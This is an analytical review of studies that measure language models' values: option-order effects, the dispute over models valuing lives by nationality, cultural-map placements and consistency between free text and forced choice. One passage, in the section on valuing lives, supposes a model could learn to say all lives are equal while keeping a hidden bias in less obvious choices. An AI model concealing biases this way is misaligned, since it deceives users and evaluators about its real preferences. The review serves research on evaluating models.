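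The other rows don't have this problem. Kamal and colleagues converted substitute labels back to the originals before comparing answers, so the 0.771 means new labels alone often changed the models' answers to value questions. Excluding option order, average consistency is about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for value questions. Value questions are therefore less stable, but most of their instability also occurs with factual questions. A change from "agree" to "strongly agree" also counts as much as a complete reversal, and factual questions don't allow such partial changes.

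Qwen was generally the most stable of the four model families under reordering. Among Qwen's results, changing the prompt had the weakest statistical effect on the Political Compass Test and the strongest on ARC, the science test. In the other three families, the effects were larger on all three sets of value questions than on any of the factual ones.

### What counterbalancing can recover

*Counterbalancing* means asking the same question in every option order and averaging the answers. Survey researchers have long done this with people. It cancels a preference for a position, but the average usually understates the underlying preference for an answer.

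Take a question with two answers, A and B, where the letters stand for the content of the answers and stay with them when they move. Suppose that half the time the model follows the content, and then favours A with a probability of 0.8. The other half of the time it picks whatever comes first. If A comes first, the probability of choosing it is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$$

and if A comes second, it is

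$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$$

A researcher who used only the first order would find that the model chooses A 90% of the time, while one who used only the second would find 40%, a mild preference for B. Counterbalancing averages these to 65%, which correctly shows a preference for A but understates the 80% rate at which the model chooses A when it follows the content.

The two separate figures contain more information than their average. The gap between them, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, is the share of the time that the model simply picks the first slot. In the remaining half it chose A often enough to produce the 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 gives back 0.8. In general, if $p_1$ is the probability of choosing A when it comes first and $p_2$ the probability when it comes second, the underlying preference is

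$$q = \frac{p_2}{1-(p_1-p_2)}$$

This works only if the model switches between following the content and picking the first slot. The first slot may instead give every answer a fixed boost, which matters most when the content leaves the choice close. In that case, the natural method is to average the log-odds of the two figures, and the same 0.9 and 0.4 imply a preference of about 71%. Data from one question can't show which account is right, but researchers who publish the results for each order let others try both methods.

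Setting the temperature to 0 makes this problem worse, because the model in the example would always choose whichever option came first. Counterbalancing would then give 50% for each option, and the results would no longer show any preference.

Longer lists are also harder to balance, since four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list takes only as many versions as there are options and puts each option in each position once. An agreement scale is no longer recognisable as a scale if its options are shuffled, as in "disagree, strongly agree, agree, strongly disagree". Researchers often just reverse it, which swaps the ends but leaves the middle options in the middle.

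### The dispute over valuing lives

The sharpest disagreement about answer options concerns the claim that some models value people's lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred this in *Utility Engineering* from forced choices between pairs of outcomes. Their prompt presented two "observations about the state of the world", asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They counterbalanced the order and usually ran each prompt ten times.

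From the choices, the researchers worked out a *utility* for each outcome, meaning a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. They treated utilities as noisy, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each outcome. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the standardised difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the preferences are coherent. In tests of 23 models on 500 outcomes, coherence rose with scale. The largest models hardly ever preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and then $z$ to $x$. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the triples. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that models develop value systems as they grow.

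To compare lives, they varied both the country and the number of people saved, then fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as a given number in another. By this method, one Japanese life had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives, and the model ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American lives.

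The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of people saved. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, a rate of ten to one means that changing the country matters as much as saving ten times as many people. That could reflect a large national preference, or a small one in a model that barely distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100.

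#### With and without "no preference"

Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced format had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of 11 countries from the exchange-rate study, in both orders. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint. They conclude that the preferences are largely constructed in response to the format.

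Like GPT-4o, other models often take neutral options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of stated choices. "Depends" isn't quite the same as indifference, since it may be a reasonable answer when the question leaves out information needed to decide.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced pairs can still capture indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving a car and receiving $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. They infer that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A", and that counterbalancing correctly turns this into a 50–50 split. Across many models, the utilities predicted choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

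The car example suggests that position determines the choice when two outcomes are close in value. It doesn't show that they are exactly equal, because a strong bias towards A could also hide a slight preference. The better fit is only weak evidence for the indifference theory, since averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the position effect.

Still, counterbalancing casts doubt on Khan and colleagues' explanation. If a model had no leaning between countries and chose only by position or label, its scores would be equal after the researchers averaged over both directions. The four-point scores were not equal, so unless the differences were noise, something about the countries affected the answers.

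A neutral option can also hide a bias. Mazeika and colleagues observe that GPT-4o may deny preferring one nationality if asked outright, and a model can make the same denial by choosing "no preference". A chatbot's developers would presumably want it to say that all lives are equal, and it could learn to say so while keeping a bias that shows up in less obvious choices. But if the bias appears only when the model has no neutral option, it could equally be a tie-breaking rule. Consistent choices don't rule this out, because a model that always chose the country earlier in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent without valuing Albanians above Zambians.

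Khan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two studies also scored different things. They averaged ratings of single lives, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from curves over different numbers of lives. The four-point result reproduces the general finding of unequal treatment but doesn't test the ten-to-one rate. The five-point result doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if asked to compare ten people with one. The phrase "implied state of the world" is also ambiguous, because a model could take the question to be about which piece of news implies a better world instead of whom to save.

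#### Newer models

Later experiments support the coherence more than the precise rates. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 93.4% of those about saving lives in different countries.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make forced choices either with no context or while writing something such as a news article or Reddit post. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, partly because the list ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and almost any sensible ranking would agree on those. For outcomes about human lives in seven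 regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and Qwen's correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.42.

Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives, because Trhlik and colleagues define a rate as the ratio of two utilities. That ratio can also become very large when the second utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the most extreme shifts. Changing the writing task also doesn't strictly preserve meaning, since a Reddit post and a news article have different readers and conventions.

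Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' utilities hold beyond forced choices between two options. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

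Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Explicitly urging the models to do their best raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. The rankings were coherent but had no measurable effect on how well the models wrote. They could still affect decisions that involve the ranked outcomes directly, such as which of two countries should receive a shipment of medicine first.

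## Placing models on the world cultural map

A model's answer to one survey question is weak evidence of which culture it resembles overall, so many researchers combine its answers to ten questions into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel created this map to arrange countries by their values.

### How the map works

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Countries tend to move towards the upper right as they become richer and better educated.

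Five of the ten questions mainly determine the horizontal position. They ask how happy the respondent is, whether most people can be trusted, whether the respondent has signed a petition, how justifiable homosexuality is, and which two of four national goals matter most (keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech). The other five mainly determine the vertical position. They cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn, such as independence or obedience.

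Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews. They standardised the answers to each question, so that a four-point scale and a ten-point scale became comparable, and then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents, and two such sums became the axes. If $a_k$ is someone's answer to question $k$, $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the human answers, and $w_k$ is the question's weight, the horizontal position is

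$$x = 1.81\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{a_k-m_k}{s_k} + 0.38$$

The vertical position has its own weights and uses 1.61 and −0.01 as the constants. A country's position is an average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, Tao and colleagues put its ten answers through the same formulas, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data.

The map therefore shows a model as if it were one respondent, while each country's point is the average of a national sample. A single respondent can easily land far from every country. The trust question, for example, has only two answers, so the standard deviation of the human answers can't be more than about half the gap between them. A model that switches from one answer to the other moves at least two standard deviations on that question. A country would move that far only if all its respondents made the same switch.

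The two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers, although by Inglehart and Welzel's calculation they account for over 70% of the variation between countries. The axes exist only because people's answers to different questions are correlated in certain ways. Libovický tested whether models' answers are correlated in the same ways by treating each repeated run of a model as a respondent and correlating the answers to every pair of questions. On the resulting measure, the correlation patterns of human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The pattern of the Mistral model whose average answers came very close to the Americans' was 1.62 away from the American pattern.

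This isn't necessarily a fault in the model. If it had one steady set of values, its answers would vary between runs only by chance, so we wouldn't expect them to correlate as different people's answers do. But it means that a model's position on the map only summarizes ten answers. We can infer something about a Swede's other opinions from the Swede's position, but a model at the same point may not share those opinions.

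### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden. GPT-4 was not especially close to any country; Australia was 0.86 units away. Jordan was the farthest country from each of these four models.

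The five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree. They varied more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the global average. Tao and colleagues found no trend over time and no systematic effect of their ten wordings. The wordings differed by only a word or two, so this was a mild test of sensitivity to wording.

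### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with a harder test of wording and a wider set of models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models, including four Chinese ones and AceGPT, a model further trained on Arabic text. They calibrated the map with the 88 countries that had complete data.

The researchers wrote each of Tao and colleagues' ten prompts in three tones, making thirty prompts. The standard tone kept the original wording. The friendly prompts added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively". In a separate test, the researchers repeated one standard prompt ten times with different *random seeds*, the starting numbers for a model's random choice of words.

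For each model and question they calculated two kinds of noise: the standard deviation of the answers across seeds, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, and across prompts, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$. They compared these with the spread between models, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, which is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. The noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

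Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure because, at that level, asking the question once can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

Suppose the seed noise is 0.5, the prompt noise is 0.6 and the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio is 1.1, so the question fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the root. This gives

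$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.6^2}}{1.0} \approx 0.78$$

and the question passes. The verdict depends on the formula, with no change in the data.

Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative but chose the plain sum as a conservative upper limit on the noise. An upper limit is conservative for showing that a measurement is good enough, but not for showing that it is too noisy, because the ratio can exceed 1 even when the actual noise is smaller than the signal. They report ratios above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). Combining the standard deviations in their full results with the root formula instead reduces this to 37 pairs (32%).

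The table shows their positions for each model under the standard tone and the number of questions that fail by each formula.

| Model | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Fail by sum | Fail by root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
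| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The differences between the commercial models are hard to interpret. Nguyen and Ahmad ran GPT-4o's thirty prompts at its normal sampling temperature, so the variation between prompts already includes some random variation, and adding the seed noise counts that part twice. They ran Claude at deterministic settings, so its seed noise is zero by design. The true ratios are probably lower for GPT-4o and higher for Claude.

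The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings. If the wordings shift a model's answers independently, averaging cuts that noise by a factor of about three. Averaging doesn't remove a shift shared by all ten wordings, which is why the effect of tone matters.

### What moved the answers

Changing the tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 map units and Mistral-7B by up to 2.41. Nguyen and Ahmad compare the larger shift to the distances between countries. On Tao and colleagues' map, it would be more than half the distance from Finland to Jordan.

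The two maps may not have the same scale, though. Nguyen and Ahmad built theirs from national averages, which vary much less than individuals' answers. If they also used that smaller variation to standardise the models' answers, every answer would land further from the centre, which could explain GPT-4o-mini's unusually large 6.05. Mistral's shift is also hard to interpret, because the model gave usable answers to the questions about God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts. Tone could have affected which answers were usable as well as their content.

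On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models towards self-expression and secular values. This counts as instability only if the tone doesn't change what the prompt asks for, which is doubtful. One combative prompt tells the model that it is a human being and then tells it to "give your true answer", which a model could reasonably take as permission to drop the role. A model told to answer decisively could also reasonably choose 10 over 8.

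The standard prompt has a similar ambiguity. Someone who gave the average answer to all ten questions would land at 0.38 on the horizontal axis and −0.01 on the vertical one. Several of the prompts asked GPT-4o to be an average or typical human being, and it landed at 3.66 and 0.18. Either its estimate of the average human being's answers was far off, or it wasn't answering as one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the homosexuality question vary less than the term "sign flips" suggests. Nguyen and Ahmad apply the term to 25 of its 29 answers, but they count any change from its answer to the first prompt, even from 8 to 7. If that first answer was unusual, the others could all differ from it and still mostly agree with each other.

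The homosexuality question looked reliable across the whole group, with a median ratio of 0.57, partly because some models answered 10 for every prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad count four such models, but their full results show a standard deviation of about 1.5 across prompts for one of them, Phi3-Mini, so the correct number seems to be three.

Two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. These refusals were partly due to chance, because when the researchers repeated the standard prompt at a higher temperature, AceGPT answered the national pride question in five of ten runs, and Llama answered the homosexuality question in three.

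Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had tended to refuse the survey's question, "How important is God in your life?" With the new wording, the question had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45, and a worst case of 7.31. Restoring the original wording lowered the median to 0.95 and the worst case to 3.16. The abortion question, which hadn't changed, then became the least reliable item only because the question about God had improved. Nguyen and Ahmad instead suggest that the paraphrase had hidden a problem which then reappeared in the abortion question.

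### Differences between models and between countries

The main weakness of the ratio is that its signal, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, measures how much the models differ from one another. When they all agree, the signal is small and the ratio is large.

If twelve models averaged about 9 on the homosexuality question, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between them, and each model's own answers varied by 0.4, the ratio of within-model to between-model variation would be 1.33, a clear failure. The question would be a poor way to tell these models apart, but still an excellent way to tell them from Jordanians, whose average is 1.3. The natural yardstick for comparing models with countries is the spread between countries, which Libovický used.

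This explains how Nguyen and Ahmad could find so much noise and still confirm the earlier study's main result. Under the standard tone, all ten models they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map. The models' average position was 0.39 map units from the one Nguyen and Ahmad give for Tao and colleagues' GPT models. But on the vertical axis the ten ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, and four were on the traditional side. As with the GPT models, the agreement is about self-expression, so calling it "Western" in general slightly overstates it.

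Guessing could produce some of this agreement. A model that picked numbers at random on the homosexuality scale would average 5.5, which is much closer to the American mean of 6.5 than to Jordan's. A shared leaning is more likely to be real if it also appears in tests where guessing and habits in using rating scales would have different effects.

### The same leaning in other tests

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. They used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and asked each one twenty times. Before comparing the ratings, they subtracted each model's or person's average rating from their individual ratings. A model that rated everything highly would therefore not look American for that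 reason, and random ratings would resemble neither country.

This comparison leaves out five models that refused some questions. All the others resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. Their similarity to the Americans was higher by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Asking the questions in the language of the group being compared raised the similarity by only about 0.04.

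Haslett and colleagues found the same pattern on a questionnaire about moral foundations such as loyalty and purity, but that result is harder to trust because even the average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people. The Americans' answers were apparently easier to match in general. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the gap was larger for every model than for the Chinese average.

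Models also show this leaning when they aren't asked about their values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models sixty everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel advice. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, could receive either religious or secular comfort. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more secular or traditional, and more self-expressive or survival-oriented, than a balanced reply to the same request. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular and self-expressive. The study also asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between prepared replies. Their preferences varied widely within every country, and the models' range covered only 41% of those preferences.

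Language made more difference here than in the Chinese–American comparison. The leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The judge agreed with the human labels in 80–91% of cases, depending on the language and the axis, so its errors could explain small differences between languages but not a pattern as uniform as the English one.

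*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten pieces of advice to choose from. Each piece represented one of ten cultural regions without naming it, and the researchers balanced the order of the options. Every model chose the Nordic advice most often. On average, models chose it 20.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected from random choice, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 30.6%. Models chose Eastern European and Middle Eastern advice least often, at under 6% each.

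The preference is for Nordic advice more than for Western advice, since the sub-Saharan African answers, at 11.5%, did slightly better than those of the English-speaking world, at 11.3%. An OpenAI model wrote all the answers from descriptions of each region's values. Human reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable, but the Nordic ones may have been popular because a language model can easily make consensus and equality sound appealing.

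In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the map's ten questions into practical choices. Instead of asking how important religion is, for example, they asked whether the model would support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Three small models were already in the upper right of the map when asked directly, and the practical choices moved them further that way. Some of this shift may come from the scoring, which converted the probability of choosing an option into a position on the original scale. A model that was 90% likely to pick the secular option therefore scored as strongly secular, although a person with only mildly secular views could pick it just as reliably.

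Researchers disagree about why models lean this way. Tao and colleagues suggested that the cause might be English prompts, skewed training text or the values of an American development team, and that human feedback during training might also have contributed. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute only the training-text explanation to them, and object that the Chinese Qwen models still lean towards self-expression. That objection carries limited weight unless we know how much of Qwen's training text was Chinese and what it contained. The results from Chinese models do count against the idea that a model simply takes on the values of its developers' country. English prompts can't be the whole explanation either, since Haslett and colleagues found that models' answers also resembled Americans' when the prompts were in Chinese.

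## Answer options versus free text: studies that find consistency and studies that do not

A model's position on the map means little if it changes when the model answers in its own words. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to *GYROval* (2026), forced choice systematically changes models' answers, but the direction of the change is still in dispute.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models answered about as consistently as people. But Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found severe instability and argued that multiple-choice surveys are inadequate for judging a model's cultural alignment. The two studies measured different things, and both findings are somewhat weaker than they sound.

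### Eight thousand questions

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The full set has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics if every paraphrase and translation is counted, and about 760 questions on 180 topics if they are not.

The researchers compared a model's answers to paraphrases of one question, to related questions on one topic, and to the same question in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They also compared multiple-choice answers with free text. The main models were GPT-4o and open models of 34 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi. For multiple choice, they randomised the option order and used the probabilities of the answer labels where available.

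To measure inconsistency, they converted each answer into probabilities of supporting and opposing the topic. They then found the distribution that was closest overall to all of the answers, and averaged the answers' distances from this centre. If $P$ is one answer, $C$ is the centre and $M$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i C_i \ln\frac{C_i}{M_i}}$$

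(The paper's formula has no square root, but the maximum values it gives are correct only with one.)

If a model is certain of "support" under one wording and certain of "oppose" under another, the centre is an even split, and each answer is $\sqrt{0.144+0.072} \approx 0.46$ away from it. This is the maximum distance for two options; for three, the maximum is about 0.56. A model that moves from 55% support to 45% support also changes its more likely answer, but it scores only about 0.04 because both answers are close to an even split.

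For comparison, 165 Americans recruited online answered the questions on controversial American topics, 84 for the test of related questions and 81 for the test of paraphrases. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. Across both tests, the large models were at least as consistent as the people.

The comparison favors the models because people could only answer yes or no. Each change of answer therefore counted as a complete reversal, while a model could switch sides and score only 0.04. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates human inconsistency, and the gap narrowed when they used a measure based only on the chosen answers. The human sample was also small, with each of the 84 people answering questions on one of 28 topics, or about three people per topic. The evidence supports the claim that the models are about as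 consistent as people, but not that they are more consistent.

### Euthanasia and women's rights

Llama 3 was much less consistent on some topics than on others. Its inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The human participants were similarly uneven.

Llama 3 may have had a settled view on euthanasia despite the high score on that topic. The five questions include whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone could coherently answer yes to all three, but the scoring counts a yes to the first two as support and a yes to the third as opposition. The questions on women's rights, which include one on equal pay for equal work, are less likely to produce this kind of split.

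The models also tended to say "yes" whatever the question. A model that always did so would score 0 on women's rights, where "yes" always means support, and close to the maximum on euthanasia, where "yes" means support on three questions and opposition on two. This tendency doesn't fully explain the results, because sex education was one of the topics on which models were most consistent, even though "yes" means opposition on two of its four questions.

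The same problem affects the comparison of controversial and uncontroversial topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent within uncontroversial topics as within controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial American topics, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, but in only 65% of the questions on controversial ones. A tendency to answer "yes" would therefore make the uncontroversial answers look more consistent.

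Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics when the researchers only paraphrased a question. Paraphrasing doesn't change what "yes" means, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The researchers used GPT-4 to label topics as controversial or uncontroversial, and human annotators only partly agreed with the labels. They rated 77% of the topics it labeled controversial as controversial, but also 46% of those it labeled uncontroversial.

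### Whether a base model's consistency shows a stance

Base models were more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. The base version of Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.12 on related questions, compared with 0.19 for the fine-tuned version. Its scores also varied less across topics, ranging from 0.07 to 0.20, while the fine-tuned version's ranged from 0 to 0.45. Fine-tuned models were generally less consistent across paraphrases too, though Llama 3 was an exception.

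These scores could mean that a base model has steadier values, or only that its output hardly changes. A model that gives "support" and "oppose" equal probability on every question gets a perfect score without taking a side. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, where they note that a scoring method that gave every option equal probability would be the most robust possible but meaningless.

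Shen and colleagues gave 206 World Values Survey questions to models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and varied the prompts and options. Most base models changed their top answer more often than their fine-tuned versions did, even though their probabilities moved less. Shen and colleagues infer that the base models' options had similar probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change the top answer. Such a model would appear consistent if measured by changes in its probabilities, but inconsistent if measured by how often its top answer changed.

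Conversely, a fine-tuned model scores as highly inconsistent on the measure used by Moore and colleagues if it is confident that euthanasia should be legal and equally confident that people could misuse it. A base model with probabilities near 50% on both questions scores as consistent. That score would be evidence of a stance only if the base model's probabilities were also clearly on one side and stayed there for reasons related to the topic. Moore and colleagues consider consistency necessary for having a value, but not enough to show that a model has the right values.

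### Comparing free text with people's answers

Kabir and colleagues tested whether models' answers resemble people's more closely when the models don't have to choose an option. They used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions, and gave each model a persona, such as "a married male from Berlin, Germany", aged 52 and highly educated. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, mainly with personas from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States.

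Each question came in four formats. One listed the original options, and another reversed them. The other two replaced the question with a statement and asked for a free-text opinion, with either an instruction to take a clear stance or an invitation to "feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o matched each free-text answer to a survey option.

For the World Values Survey questions, they counted exact matches with the country's survey answer and calculated a second score that gave partial credit for near misses. Missing by one step on a ten-point scale lowers the partial-credit score by about 1 point out of 100 but lowers the exact-match score by 10, because there are only ten questions. The table shows their English results, averaged over the five models.

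| Format | Germany, partial credit | Bangladesh, partial credit | US, partial credit | All three, partial credit | All three, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69.2 | 72.8 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 43.3 |
| Reversed options | 70.9 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 35.3 |
| Free text, clear stance | 60.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 37.3 |
| Free text, no demand | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 40.0 |

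These averages only weakly support the claim that models resemble people more when they can answer freely. With partial credit, the freest format scored 3.4 points higher than the original options, or about a third of one question. On exact matches, the original options scored highest. Free text produced a large gain only for the United States, and much of that gain came from Llama 3.3, whose score rose from 46.7 to over 75.

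Kabir and colleagues instead counted how often each format gave a model its best score for a country. Measured by exact matches, the original options did best in about a third of the English cases, which Kabir and colleagues regard as poor. But if the format made no difference, each of the four would do best about a quarter of the time. The original options look worse with prompts in local languages, but those figures aren't reliable, because three columns of the Bengali results for Bangladesh repeat the English results, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

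The evidence of instability is stronger. When GPT-4o answered as a Bangladeshi man, it matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the original options but on only four with the options reversed. Mistral Large 2's matches rose from two to four. Across all models and countries, reversing the options moved the partial-credit score up or down by an average of 8.2 points. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the overall averages for the two orders were almost the same. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the movement was probably chance.

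For the United States, the ranking of the six cultural dimensions in each model's answers to Hofstede's questions correlated with the ranking in the human data at 0.09 to 0.49 with the original options and 0.66 to 0.89 with free text. This is the best evidence that free text brings models' answers closer to people's, but the improvement didn't extend to the other countries. For Germany, no English correlation was above 0.20 in any format, and for Bangladesh the freest format did no better on average than the original options.

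Only three of the 60 English correlations were statistically significant. All three came from free text, but chance alone could produce about as many. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each dimension across the three countries, but random guessing would put three countries in the right order one time in six.

The free-text versions also change the questions as well as the format. "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" became a request for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who would choose 7 out of 10 might well disagree with that statement. Hofstede's questionnaire asks respondents how important it is to them to have pleasant people to work with. The free-text version for Germany says that this is of utmost importance "for the Germans", so a model could answer from what it knows about Germans. A difference in answers between the formats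 could therefore come from the new wording.

### Turning free text into a score

Every comparison between free text and survey options also depends on how a person or program classifies the text. Moore and colleagues asked models for a paragraph of arguments about a question, then used Llama 3 to classify which answer the paragraph favoured. They checked its labels against those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and the median agreement was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since all three classifiers were language models, they could make the same mistakes.

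With this method, most models were slightly less consistent across related questions in free text than in multiple choice. The difference was largest for Yi and a Japanese model from Stability AI, which were 27% and 57% more consistent in multiple choice. Llama 2 was 20% less consistent in multiple choice. These results don't resemble the strong drift towards disagreement that Röttger and colleagues found in free text. The task was milder, though, because models were asked for arguments and didn't have to take a side. A paragraph may therefore favour "yes" only because the model found more to write on that side.

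Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found 95.7% of them correct. The disagreements were mostly about God, abortion and homosexuality, where people found it hard to turn a hedged answer into a number from 1 to 10. Cultures differ a great deal on these questions, so classification errors are likely to affect the answers that matter most for comparing cultures.

GPT-4o could not classify about 5% of the free-text answers for Germany and 5% to 7% of those for the United States, mostly answers about God and abortion. It classified every answer for Bangladesh and the Philippines. The researchers suggest that the vague answers reflect secular and individualistic societies, where people regard such matters as private. The results fit this explanation, but four countries are too few to test it, and the models may instead be reproducing a stereotype of Westerners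 as reluctant to judge.

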